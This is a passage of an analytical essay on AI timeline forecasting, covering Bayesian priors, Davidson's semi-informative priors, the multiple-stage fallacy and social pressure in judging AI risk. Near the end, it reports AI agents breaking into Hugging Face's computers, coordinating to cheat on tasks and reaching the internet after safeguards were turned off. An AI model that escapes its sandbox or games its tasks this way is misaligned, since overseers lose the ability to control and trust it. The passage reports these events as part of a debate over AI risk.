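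So far the data do not favor either side. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally accurate. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks, including the risk from AI. A more direct test is due in 2030, when a tournament question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists will be resolved. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he will have done so by then, and the experts gave 9%.

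## Starting probabilities and the burden of proof

Someone can arrive at a probability as low as the superforecasters' 1% without studying AI, just by thinking that the claim is wild and that wild claims are nearly always wrong. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, calls this "default scepticism". On this view, a forecast of the largest and fastest change in human history needs extraordinary evidence. Williams is broadly sympathetic to the skeptics, but he knows of no knockdown argument on their side. He thinks their best arguments show at most that the believers are wrong about speed and scale.

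In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky tried to work out what would justify this reaction, which he had also had himself. He was defending the view that AI able to automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology had a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about a 50% chance by 2060 and about a two-thirds chance by 2100. He suggested that people who find a claim too wild to believe usually have in mind some simple way of looking at it that makes it very unlikely. If a founder says that her startup will be the next Google, for example, her listeners think of the huge number of startups that were not. That gives them a prior, or starting probability, and they can then ask what makes this startup different.

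Bayes' rule gives the size of the burden of proof. The odds after seeing some evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Getting from 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to two thirds (2 to 1) takes evidence that is eight times likelier if the claim is true. Getting there from one in a thousand takes evidence that is about 2,000 times likelier. Two people can therefore agree on how strong the data on chips and benchmarks is and still end up far apart because they had different starting probabilities.

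### One century among thousands

Karnofsky believed that transformative AI was likely this century, and he put the chance that this is the most important century of all at 15–30%. The objection is that only one of a great many centuries can be the most important. Humans have existed for between 50,000 and 5 million years, depending on who counts as human. If our future is about as long as our past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, so the prior is between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. If civilization might last for billions of years, as Karnofsky suggests, the prior falls below one in 10 million. He says this objection was close to his own biggest source of hesitation.

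He replies that our century is not a random draw. If civilization lasts for billions of years, we live very near its beginning, when a choice can affect everything that follows. Technology has also been building on itself for only about 10,000 years. Suppose there is a 10% chance that people will launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilization within the next 10,000 years. Each of those hundred centuries then has a chance of about one in 1,000. That is far higher than one in 10 million, but he admits it is still about a hundred times too low for his claim.

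To close the rest of the gap, he points to how unusual the present is. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and he calculates that it can't keep growing at its current rate for more than about another 80 centuries. If this era of growth must end within that time, then even with no other information, this century has at least a 1 in 80 chance of containing the end. The end might be stagnation, though, so this argument makes a turning point more likely without making AI more likely. For AI in particular, he notes that people built the first programmable general-purpose computer less than a century ago.

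The objection also applies less to human-level AI than to what Karnofsky thinks will follow it. His claim requires that transformative AI arrive this century (a probability of about two thirds), that humans then stop being the main force in world events (at least a half), and that whatever replaces them be able to build a civilization that lasts for billions of years (at least a half). Multiplying these probabilities gives about 17%. A skeptic can reject the last two parts and still expect AGI by 2060. Counting centuries is also a weak argument against a specific invention. The first Moon landing could happen in only one century, but that was no reason in 1901 to rule out the twentieth.

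### Decades of trying

Another common argument is that researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since 1956 without success. This is separate from the record of failed forecasts, because a task can remain unfinished after seventy years of work even if nobody ever predicted when it would be done.

The usual starting point for this kind of problem is a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised. He imagined someone who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on each of the last N days, and asked how likely it is to rise tomorrow. If the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and every value from 0 to 100% is equally plausible before the first day, the answer is (N + 1)/(N + 2). For AI, the repeated event is a year without AGI. After 64 such years, from 1956 to 2020, the chance of another is 65/66, so the chance of AGI arriving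 in the next year is 1/66. The chance of it arriving within the 16 years to 2036 is about 20%.

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) shows why that number is too high. Laplace's rule gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. A 50% chance was unreasonable in 1956, because ambitious research projects almost never succeed in their first year. The rule's answer also depends on how long each attempt is assumed to last. If an attempt lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of success in the first ten years rises from 91% to 99%.

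#### The formula

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year. Call that chance 1/B. After n years of failure, the chance for the next year is 1/(B + n), so it falls slowly as failures accumulate. The chance of failing for m more years in a row is

(B + n − 1)/(B + n) × (B + n)/(B + n + 1) × … × (B + n + m − 2)/(B + n + m − 1)

Nearly everything cancels, leaving (B + n − 1)/(B + n + m − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives

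chance of success within m years = m / (n + m + B − 1)

With B = 300 and a start in 1956, n is 64 at the end of 2020. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 16/(64 + 16 + 299), or about 4%. By 2100 it is 80/(64 + 80 + 299), or about 18%. The formula gives an even chance of success within the first B − 1 years, so choosing B = 300 means assuming that, as of 1956, AGI had an even chance of arriving within 299 years.

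| Chance of success in the first year | Even chance within | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 year | 20% | 55% |
| 1/50 | 49 years | 12% | 41% |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 9% | 33% |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 4% | 18% |
| 1/1,000 | 999 years | 1.5% | 7% |
| 1/3,000 | 2,999 years | 0.5% | 2.5% |

The decades of failure lower the probability of AGI less than people expect. With B = 300, someone in 2020 who ignored those decades would give AGI a 5.1% chance of arriving in the next 16 years. Taking 64 years of failure into account lowers this to 4.2%. Failure greatly lowers the estimate only for people who, like Simon and Good, expected quick success. A forecaster who says that AGI is very unlikely by 2036 is therefore relying mostly on how hard the problem looked before anyone tried it.

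For the formula to give a probability below 1% by 2100, B has to be more than about 7,800. Skeptics who put the chance that low would have to think that, before the field existed, AGI was as likely as not to need nearly 8,000 years of research. Otherwise, they would have to be almost certain that AGI is impossible, which takes a separate argument.

#### Choosing B

Davidson chose B by comparing AGI with other things people have tried to do, though he calls all of these comparisons fairly weak. The most informative, he thinks, is with ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out failures, so he conservatively estimates a 25% chance of success within a century, which gives B = 1/300. An optimistic reading gives 1/50, and he thinks anything below 1/3,000 is hard to defend.

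He also looked at how often any technology has transformed work and society. Assuming that this has happened twice, he got a first-year chance below 1/130. This is a version of the objection that AGI would change too much to be realistic, and it rules out only the most optimistic values. Famous mathematical conjectures have had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in any given year, but he doubts that solving a conjecture is much like building AGI. Finally, he checked that his method would not predict implausibly many revolutions when applied to everything scientists are working on. He guessed that they were trying to build about ten transformative technologies in 2020 and put the expected number arriving within ten years below 0.5, which suggests a ceiling of about 1/100. His preferred range for the first-year chance is 1/1,000 to 1/100.

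#### Other assumptions

The start date matters less if early years count for less than recent ones. People have arguably been trying to automate their work since at least 5000 BC, and if every year since then counted equally, the chance by 2036 would fall to about 0.2%. But far less technical progress happened in a year of the Bronze Age than in a year of the 1980s. When Davidson weights the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, everything before 1956 counts for only 139 to 220 modern years, and the estimate is about 3%.

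How one measures effort matters more. The estimates so far treat each calendar year as one attempt, but AI research has grown unusually fast. Davidson also tries counting each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI as one attempt. The number of AI papers had been growing at about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for the number of researchers in American research and development as a whole, so more attempts fit into each year. This raises the estimate for 2036 from about 4% to about 8%. Counting each 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run instead raises it to about 15%.

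His overall figures combine all three measures and include some chance that AGI is impossible. He sets the initial weights by intuition, then shifts weight away from the versions under which AGI by 2020 was most likely.

| Assumption | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success in the first year | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on a start in 2000 instead of 1956 | 0% | 15% | 80% |
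| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researchers' time | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on training compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **AGI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
| **AGI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

The central estimate for 2060 is about 13%. For the high estimate, Davidson chose a later start date of 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. The later date raises the estimate because it removes most of the failures.

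One of his cautious assumptions has already proved too low. It put the cost of the most expensive training run before the end of 2036 at $100 million, compared with $1 billion in his central estimate. By early 2025, training GPT-4.5 had cost about four times the cautious figure.

#### What the model leaves out

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that the model treats AI research as a series of Bernoulli trials, meaning repeated attempts that either succeed or fail. This is unrealistic because it makes AGI more likely in 1957 than in any later year, even though researchers then lacked most of the tools they would need. Davidson tested a more realistic version in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. When both versions have the same chance of success in the first century, their yearly chances are within a factor of two of each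 other after about fifty years. Making success unlikely in the 1950s just moves that probability into later decades.

A bigger limitation is that the model, by design, leaves out what AI can do. In 2021 this made its near-term numbers too high, since the systems of the time were obviously far from AGI. Assuming that AGI would not arrive by 2025 lowered Davidson's estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. By late 2026 the omitted evidence mostly favored higher numbers. The six years since 2020 barely change the simple formula's result. With B = 300, the chance by 2100 has fallen from 18% to 17%, and the drop would be the same whether AI had learned to write software in that time or had made no progress at all.

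So 20% by 2100 is a starting point, and Karnofsky needed other evidence to reach two thirds. Simon and Vasco, in *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky’s AI timelines*, checked whether he had it. They fitted curves to three sources: Davidson's report, Cotra's biological anchors and a survey of AI researchers. The curves gave a chance of between 11% and 42% by 2060, below Karnofsky's 50%. They still found his number reasonable, partly because Cotra's report and the survey both gave about 50% by then. They gave Davidson's prior only 5% of the weight, so Karnofsky's confidence depended almost entirely on the other two sources. Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which produced both Cotra's report and Davidson's, and he disclosed this.

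### Two centuries of steady growth

The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for more than 200 years. At 3% a year, it doubles every 23 years. AI that could automate science might raise growth to 100% a year or more, so that the economy doubles at least once a year. Skeptics say the world doesn't change that fast. They add that if such a change were coming, growth should be speeding up by now, but in the richest countries it has been slowing down.

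Karnofsky answers that 200 years is a short stretch of economic history. Over thousands of years, growth has mostly accelerated. Suppose an economy takes 1,000 years to double, then 500, then 250, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. However many doublings follow, they all fit within 2,000 years. If that pattern continued indefinitely, output would therefore become infinite on a definite date, which never happens with a constant growth rate.

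David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, fitted a curve of this general kind to economic history in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. The curve, extended forward, shows explosive growth sometime between 2043 and 2065. No real economy can become infinite, so the curve has to fail at some point, and Karnofsky warns against putting much weight on the dates.

The old acceleration plausibly came from a loop that ran for most of history: more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output further. The loop weakened when families in richer countries began having fewer children. AI that can do research could restore it, because a richer economy could then build more researchers. Karnofsky suggests that on this view the last two centuries could be a "blip".

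But the case for steady growth is stronger than that word implies. Our figures for ancient economies are rough estimates, while the much better modern figures show no sustained acceleration. Growth also stayed within a narrow range while railways, electricity and computers spread, though people expected great things of all of them. If something changed 200 years ago, a curve fitted mostly to earlier years may be a poor guide to future growth.

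Davidson weighed both cases in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defining explosive growth as more than 30% a year. He concluded that "both explosive growth and stagnation are plausible" by 2100, and that economics gives no good reason to dismiss transformative AI this century. This modest conclusion seems right. Two centuries of economic data are decent evidence about the next ten years but much weaker evidence about the next seventy-five. Karnofsky says the growth argument makes him especially skeptical of transformative AI by 2036.

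The objection is also about AI's effects, so it counts against transformative AI more than against HLMI.

### Multiplying ten steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, reach a very low probability by a different method. They wrote the paper for a contest that Open Philanthropy held to find challenges to its views on AI. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and stress that this is a much stricter requirement than expensive superhuman AI or cheap AI that is good at only some things. They then list ten conditions that must all be met by 2043.

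| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns new tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for a human's worth of work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Delays that AI itself causes don't derail it | 90% |
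| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Economic depressions don't derail it | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

None of these numbers looks extreme, but the probabilities for the five technical steps alone multiply to about 1%, which accounts for most of the low final estimate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders still consider transformative AGI rather likely by 2100.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had attacked this style of argument years earlier in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. When Trump had passed four of the stages, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance, but prediction markets had him at 74%, and he went on to win the nomination.

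Yudkowsky's main complaint is that people estimate conditional probabilities badly. The probability of each stage should assume that all the earlier ones have succeeded, but people rarely adjust enough for how different the world would then be. They also tend to overlook other routes to the same result. They prefer moderate probabilities to ones like 95%, so anyone can make an event look impossible by dividing it into enough stages.

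A small example shows how large the error can be. Suppose there is an even chance that AGI is an easy problem, in which case each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success, and an even chance that it is a hard one, in which case each step has a 30% chance. Looked at separately, every step has a 60% chance. Multiplying ten of those gives 0.6%. But the correct answer is

½ × 0.9^10 + ½ × 0.3^10 = 17%

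The simple product is almost thirty times lower than the true probability of 17%, because it ignores the correlation between steps. Success at the first step is evidence that the problem is easy, so the chance of success is 75% at the second step, 84% at the third and 88% at the fourth, and keeps rising toward 90%. A forecaster who knows the steps are correlated but raises the later ones only to 70% gets 2.4%, which is still seven times too low. If another way to build AGI would work 10% of the time when the ten-step route fails, the true probability rises from 17% to about 26%.

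Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about this objection. They say that each of their probabilities assumes success at the earlier steps, and that some would be far lower otherwise. If the conditional probabilities are right, multiplying them is correct. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post made the same defense. One recalled that the best forecasters in a large prediction project routinely broke questions into stages, and another complained that people can use the word "fallacy" to dismiss an estimate without finding a mistake in it.

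The dispute is then about individual numbers, and some of theirs look low. The fifth step assumes that AI can already learn any job, do it for less than $25 an hour and use cheap robots. Its owners would profit from almost every extra chip and power plant, yet the estimated chance that they build enough by 2043 is only 46%. Slow construction could justify that number if the earlier steps finish late, but not if they finish in the early 2030s.

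The 16% for running costs also looks low. It rests on the assumption that computing has to become at least 100,000 times more cost-efficient. According to Epoch AI's data, better algorithms and cheaper chips together improve efficiency about fourfold a year, which would achieve that in a little over eight years. Those figures describe training, and the cost of running a model may fall at a different rate, but a one-in-six chance over twenty years is hard to justify without a strong reason to expect a slowdown. Raising only three of the ten probabilities, running costs to 50% and both fast learning and chips and power to 80%, increases the overall probability from 0.4% to about 4%.

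That is still a low figure, partly because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use a demanding definition. If the definition didn't include cheap robots, for instance, their estimate would have one fewer step. Their list is most useful for showing that a forecast of AI able to do all human work depends on factories and governments as well as software.

The number of steps doesn't lower the odds by itself either. Davidson also modeled AGI as a combination of separate achievements, keeping the chance of success in the first hundred years of research at 25%. The chance by 2036 rose from 4.2% with one achievement to 6.9% with a hundred, because success in the early decades became much less likely and more of the 25% fell in the later ones. His model assumes only that at least one achievement is still missing. To get a very low probability from a list of steps, a skeptic also has to show that several difficult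 ones remain and that progress on some of them won't help with the others.

### Doubt in both directions

Some of Cotra's critics treated doubt about her model as a reason to expect nothing unusual. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander describes a general form of this mistake, which is to argue that everything will be fine because the situation is completely uncertain. He was mainly answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who argued that nobody can foresee the effects of AI and that its dangers are only a distant possibility. But Alexander says people had reasoned the same way about AI timelines for years, even though having no idea when something will happen means that it might happen soon.

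Suppose a forecaster's median estimate is that AGI will arrive in 30 years, with an 80% chance that it arrives in 20 to 45 years. A critic persuades her that her method is much less reliable than she thought, so she widens the 80% range to 10 to 90 years but keeps the same median. If her uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that AGI arrives after 2100 rises from well under 1% to about 15%, but the chance that it arrives within ten years also rises, from almost nothing to 10%. A government that had felt safe ignoring the possibility of AGI in the next decade now has more reason to prepare for it.

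Alexander suggests that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it a 50% chance. This works poorly for dates because it gives the same answer for AGI by 2030 as for AGI by 2300. Laplace's rule, which starts from much the same idea, produced a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research. A forecaster needs some comparison with past cases, but people can choose comparisons that suit them, which Alexander calls "reference class tennis". One side says that no major invention has ever wiped out humanity, and the other says that more intelligent human species have always replaced less intelligent ones. To address this, Davidson used several comparisons and acknowledged that their weights were subjective, which makes his answer less precise but harder to manipulate.

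Doubt can justify lowering a forecast. Someone who stops trusting Cotra's method, which gave almost 80% by 2100, should move toward the probability they would have given without it. If they think there is an even chance that her method is sound, and would otherwise accept Davidson's 20%, they end up at about 50%. A much harsher critic, who gives her method only a 10% chance of being sound and would otherwise put the chance of AGI this century at 1%, should still end up at about 9%.

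## Ridicule, suspected motives and social pressure

Many people thought human-level AI sounded silly, so they never looked at the case for it or estimated its probability. In February 2015 an interviewer asked Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu, about warnings that AI might one day wipe out humanity. Ng answered, in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, that he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said people may settle and overcrowd Mars in a few hundred years, but nobody can do anything useful about that now.

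Ng kept using the comparison. At a conference that December, he referred to overpopulation on Alpha Centauri instead, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI. In March 2016, he told another audience, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars," Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*.

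The joke contains the reasonable argument that if a problem is centuries away and nobody knows how to work on it, people should work on something else. But it gives no reason to believe that human-level AI is centuries away. Ng did give the interviewer one. The translation programs of 2015 had been trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and still translated worse than people, so he thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Like Chollet's call for new ideas, this doesn't set a date, and Ng didn't give a direct answer when the interviewer asked whether he expected sentient AI in 40 years.

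### Judging a claim by how strange it sounds

*Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (Yudkowsky, 2007) defines the "absurdity heuristic" as the habit of judging a claim unlikely because it is unlike anything familiar. The habit usually works, since someone who reports that a dropped cup fell upward is nearly always wrong. It fails when people could calculate the answer but go by appearances instead. Anyone who understands why cups fall can work out that a helium balloon will rise, and should believe the calculation however odd the result looks.

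In 1913 American prosecutors accused the radio pioneer Lee de Forest of selling shares in an impossible project. He had predicted that radio would carry a human voice across the Atlantic before many years. The prosecutors called his statements "absurd and deliberately misleading", but engineers sent a voice across the Atlantic by radio in 1915.

Yudkowsky thinks the habit of dismissing predictions that sound absurd works especially badly for long-range forecasts, because everyday life can change beyond recognition in fifty years. He claims that over the past few centuries, people who did this would have done better to say "I don't know". One commenter on the essay doubted this, because the absurd-sounding things that later happened are a highly selected sample. Another pointed out that how much a wrong dismissal matters depends on how confidently it was made.

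We can calculate how much a forecaster's confidence matters. Suppose one in ten strange-sounding predictions comes true, and she gives probabilities for ten of them. Her score is the product of the probabilities she gave to what actually happened, so a higher score is better.

| Probability given to each prediction | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% ("I don't know") | 0.001 |
| 10% | 0.039 |
| 1% | 0.009 |
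| 0.01% | 0.0001 |

A forecaster who gives every strange prediction a 1% chance is too confident, but she still scores about nine times better than one who says "I don't know". One who gives them a chance of 1 in 10,000 scores about ten times worse. So strangeness is a decent reason to give a prediction a low probability, but not a tiny one. How low it should be depends on how often such predictions come true, which we can't judge from how absurd they feel.

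### Films and prophecies

Human-level AI resembles science fiction. In *The media has the AI threat all wrong* (2026), the Canadian technology critic Paris Marx compared warnings about AI with HAL 9000 and *The Terminator*. Marx thinks people in the industry have spent more than a decade convincing themselves that "science fictional storylines" are close to coming true. The linguist Emily Bender argued that present AI tools share little with the thinking, feeling machines of fiction, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026).

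Films probably do distort the subject. Vivid scenes are easier to believe than dull ones, and hostile robots make better scenes than accounting software. This is a good reason to distrust detailed stories about the future, but it is little help in judging whether machines will match people at intellectual work, because some of what writers invent later happens. Jules Verne wrote about people traveling around the Moon about a century before Apollo 8.

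The comparison also tends to shift attention to sentience and malice. Marx describes the feared future as one in which chatbots "gain sentience", and Ng told an audience in 2017 that he saw no clear path to sentient AI (Stanford GSB, 2017). But HLMI needs neither feelings nor malice, so someone who rightly dismisses sentient killer robots as a fantasy could still be wrong about when HLMI will arrive.

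*Orga is not Mecha* makes a scholarly version of the charge by explaining the belief psychologically. It traces the fear of superintelligent machines to fiction and treats it as an unconscious defense, in which people worry about autonomous machines to avoid facing the environmental and social damage the industry does. This might explain why people hold the belief if it is false, but it doesn't help us find out whether the belief is false.

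Other critics compare ideas about AI to religion. In 2014 the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued in an essay that AI brings religious thinking into what should be a technical field, according to Gizmodo's *The Myth of AI Is More Harmful Than AI Itself*. Just Tech lists the usual stages of a prophecy about the end of the world: people are unhappy with a corrupt present, a prophet warns them to prepare, and a period of suffering separates the worthy from the rest before the climax.

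In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) suspects that part of the appeal of an apocalypse is that it is exciting. Wennerberg points to the futures that the AI Futures Project has described. In the one the group recommends, people wait until 2040 to create superintelligence and hold an "End Of The World Party" with champagne on the night. The plan in which nobody builds it gets a few short paragraphs.

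But a warning about climate change or nuclear war would fit most of the same stages, so the pattern doesn't distinguish false alarms from real ones. A more specific version of the charge, the Maes-Garreau law, failed when Armstrong and Sotala tested it. The forecasters also publish numbers that can turn out wrong within months, which prophets usually avoid doing. Some of the AI Futures Project's numbers turned out wrong in 2026.

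### Selling the product and changing the subject

Many critics suspect that AI companies exaggerate because it pays. Bender says that companies use "AI" to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money". Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, extends this suspicion to the companies' warnings, arguing that predictions of disaster win press coverage and impress investors. The artist and scholar Dejan Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, traces bold predictions back to the field's early days and blames vague theory and the researchers' worldviews as well as opportunism.

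In *Selling You The End Of The World*, Bode suggests that readers replace "AI" in a headline with "software automation" and see whether it still sounds impressive. This test deflates a lot of marketing, but it works less well on "software automation solves the Navier–Stokes problem", which still sounds remarkable.

The sales theory doesn't easily explain why some people were worried before they had anything to sell. AI risk dominated a conference in the summer of 2015, before OpenAI existed. The science writer Philip Ball, who is scathing about the warnings, accepts in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that many of the people making them are sincere. But he thinks alarm can still help sell AI, since a technology that could end civilization must be very powerful.

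Ball complains mainly that the warnings distract from fraud, deepfakes, AI-generated child abuse images and violations of artists' copyright. He cites the policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, who says talk of extinction may obscure these harms, whether or not anyone intends it to. Ng made a similar charge in 2017, saying that hype about evil AI was being used to "whitewash" the more serious problem of lost jobs.

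Marx's example is the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026. OpenAI had banned the future shooter's account because of violent conversations with ChatGPT but did not tell the authorities, and the shooter used a second account until the morning of the attack. Marx thinks politicians and journalists should deal with cases like this rather than with machines that might rebel in ten years.

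This argument is about where attention should go, and a person could accept it while expecting AGI in 2030. To show that one concern crowds out the other, critics would need evidence that people give less attention to present harms when they hear about future ones. Marx's example is mixed evidence. The province sued OpenAI and *Mother Jones* published its investigation of the second account in the same month that warnings of extinction filled the news. Coverage of one may still have reduced coverage of the other, but both continued.

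### The smoke-filled room

People also judge a danger by how others react to it. Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, asked students to fill out a questionnaire and then piped smoke into the room. Among students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care.

The researchers also tested eight groups of three ordinary students. If each student had been as likely to report the smoke as students who were alone, someone would have reported it in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone did in only three of the eight, though the smoke grew thick enough to make them cough. The usual explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened, so each person acts calm while checking on the others, sees that they look calm too, and concludes that nothing is wrong.

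In 2017 Yudkowsky used this experiment to argue that there would be no fire alarm for AGI. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, he wrote, because most alarms are false. It gets people out of a building because everyone knows that everyone else hears it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He thought every sign of approaching AGI would be more like the smoke, because someone could always explain it away, and people would mistake their fear of embarrassment for uncertainty about the evidence. He expected heads of AI research groups to keep dismissing the danger until the last piece was ready.

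Katja Grace, who runs the surveys of AI researchers, thinks this is wrong about fire alarms. Grace (2021) describes a filmed rerun of the experiment, in which an alarm rings and the person sitting with actors stays anyway. She also mentions a 1979 fire in a Woolworths store that killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had wanted to finish their meals. In her view, social pressure slows people down but doesn't stop them from taking a danger seriously. They usually come to do so as evidence builds up and a few of them risk embarrassment, which makes it easier for the next few.

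Later research gives another reason not to read too much into the experiment. Skeptoid reports a study of video recordings of street conflicts in which at least one bystander stepped in about 90% of the time, most often when many people were around. The two results are compatible, because in a crowd of twenty, each person needs only an 11% chance of acting for somebody to act 90% of the time. A fight is also much less ambiguous than smoke from a vent. Signs of AGI have mostly been ambiguous, so the smoke is the better comparison, but the street study suggests that large groups need only a few people willing to act early.

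### Whether 2026 supplied an alarm

In July, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that his thread got 169 million views, 28 times as many as an earlier resignation from OpenAI. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI safe, said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

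By then it was much easier to say such things in public. A congressman held up Yudkowsky and Soares's book in the US Congress in January, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026). Ball reports that Senator Bernie Sanders told the BBC's *Newsnight* that only a "moron" would ignore the experts.

People still disagreed, though. Ball and Marx published their attacks within three weeks of Coxon's resignation. Wennerberg wrote in November that he had asked at a talk by Marx why activists worried about extinction had so little to do with those protesting against data centers, and that the audience had laughed. Mowshowitz reviewed the forecasts that people shortened that month and included a section on the many remaining skeptics.

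People could read about the July break-in and keep the opinion they started with, because two different descriptions of it can both be true. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe swarms of AI agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and gain access to the internet. Ball quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who says OpenAI lacked proper security. The company had turned off safeguards against hacking, its engineers had accidentally left a route to the internet, and they could have switched the system off if they had been paying attention.

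Yudkowsky was right, up to December 2026, that no event short of AGI would settle the matter, though a single stubborn group of doubters is enough to confirm that prediction. He was less right that opinion would stay about where it was until shortly before AGI, unless AGI is very near. Politicians and company heads changed what they were willing to say without any alarm that everyone recognized, which is closer to what Grace expected.

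Some of the remaining disbelief comes from how calm the warnings sound. In a long and carefully qualified post in November, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote that there was maybe a 20% chance that AI would end normal life within a year. Wennerberg accepts that such people are sincere but says that anyone else who believed this would be out of their mind with fear. Safety researchers see their composure as discipline, but to an outsider it can look as if they don't believe their own warnings.

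### What misled Dylan Matthews

Dylan Matthews was an early scoffer at concern about AI, or at least worried about the wrong thing. In 2015, as a journalist at Vox, he went to a conference of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. He knew it for buying mosquito nets and improving the lives of farm animals. He found that most people there wanted to talk about AI, and he wrote an article warning that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was leading the movement astray.

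In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), Matthews called it "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong" and tried to work out why he had been. He had assumed that if AI were going to matter so much, mainstream institutions would be responding, with computer scientists issuing joint statements, as climate scientists did, and insurers preparing for a shock. He also distrusted anything that seemed like "futurism". He could think about self-driving cars, because companies were already testing them, but a machine that could outsmart people required too many leaps of imagination.

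Silence from institutions is evidence against a danger only to the extent that they would have spoken up if it were real. Suppose insurers would have a 30% chance of preparing for a real shock ten or twenty years away, and a 5% chance of preparing for an imaginary one. Their inaction should then lower a 20% probability that the shock is real only to about 16%. Matthews had treated the silence as much stronger evidence than that. He now thinks these institutions are worse at prediction than he had supposed, or less interested in it.

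Matthews also trusts the people he met in 2015 much more now. He points to Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, whose forecasts for 2025 were very accurate except that they underestimated revenue. He also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 projected $520 billion of spending on AI infrastructure for 2026. Matthews puts the likely total at $650–700 billion.

There are reasons for caution about this change of mind. Matthews now works for the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, which he once profiled as a journalist and which has long supported work on AI risk. He also judges the 2015 crowd partly by those who became influential, and people whose bets failed are easier to forget, though he acknowledges that another group of futurists, the Extropians, had a poor record. But his conclusion is fairly modest. He remains very skeptical of forecasts that the economy will grow 30% a year, and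 regrets only that in 2015 he would have dismissed them without listening.

### When distrust is reasonable

Nobody can examine every strange claim, so people need rules for deciding whom to believe, and being suspicious of interested parties is a sensible one. Suppose the head of an AI company says that AGI is two years away. If he would say so 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, someone who had thought it 20% likely should now think it only about 27% likely. If he is equally likely to say it either way, his statement should change nothing. It should lower the probability only if he is more likely to say it when it is false.

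Distrust also matters less when outsiders can check the evidence, as they can with chip sales and published proofs. Accepting Hubinger's 10% estimate requires trusting him, and Ball is right to complain that journalists didn't ask how Hubinger had arrived at it. METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic also requires some trust, but less.

Insularity is a separate reason to give less weight to agreement within AI safety. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to take jobs in the field, where they work with others who expect the same. Agreement among a hundred of them is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred people who formed their opinions independently. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a technical community that raised the alarm before it had built a broad coalition. The actors in Latané and Darley's experiment always stayed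 calm, but if people take their cue from those around them, two frightened actors could presumably make others leave a room that had no smoke in it.

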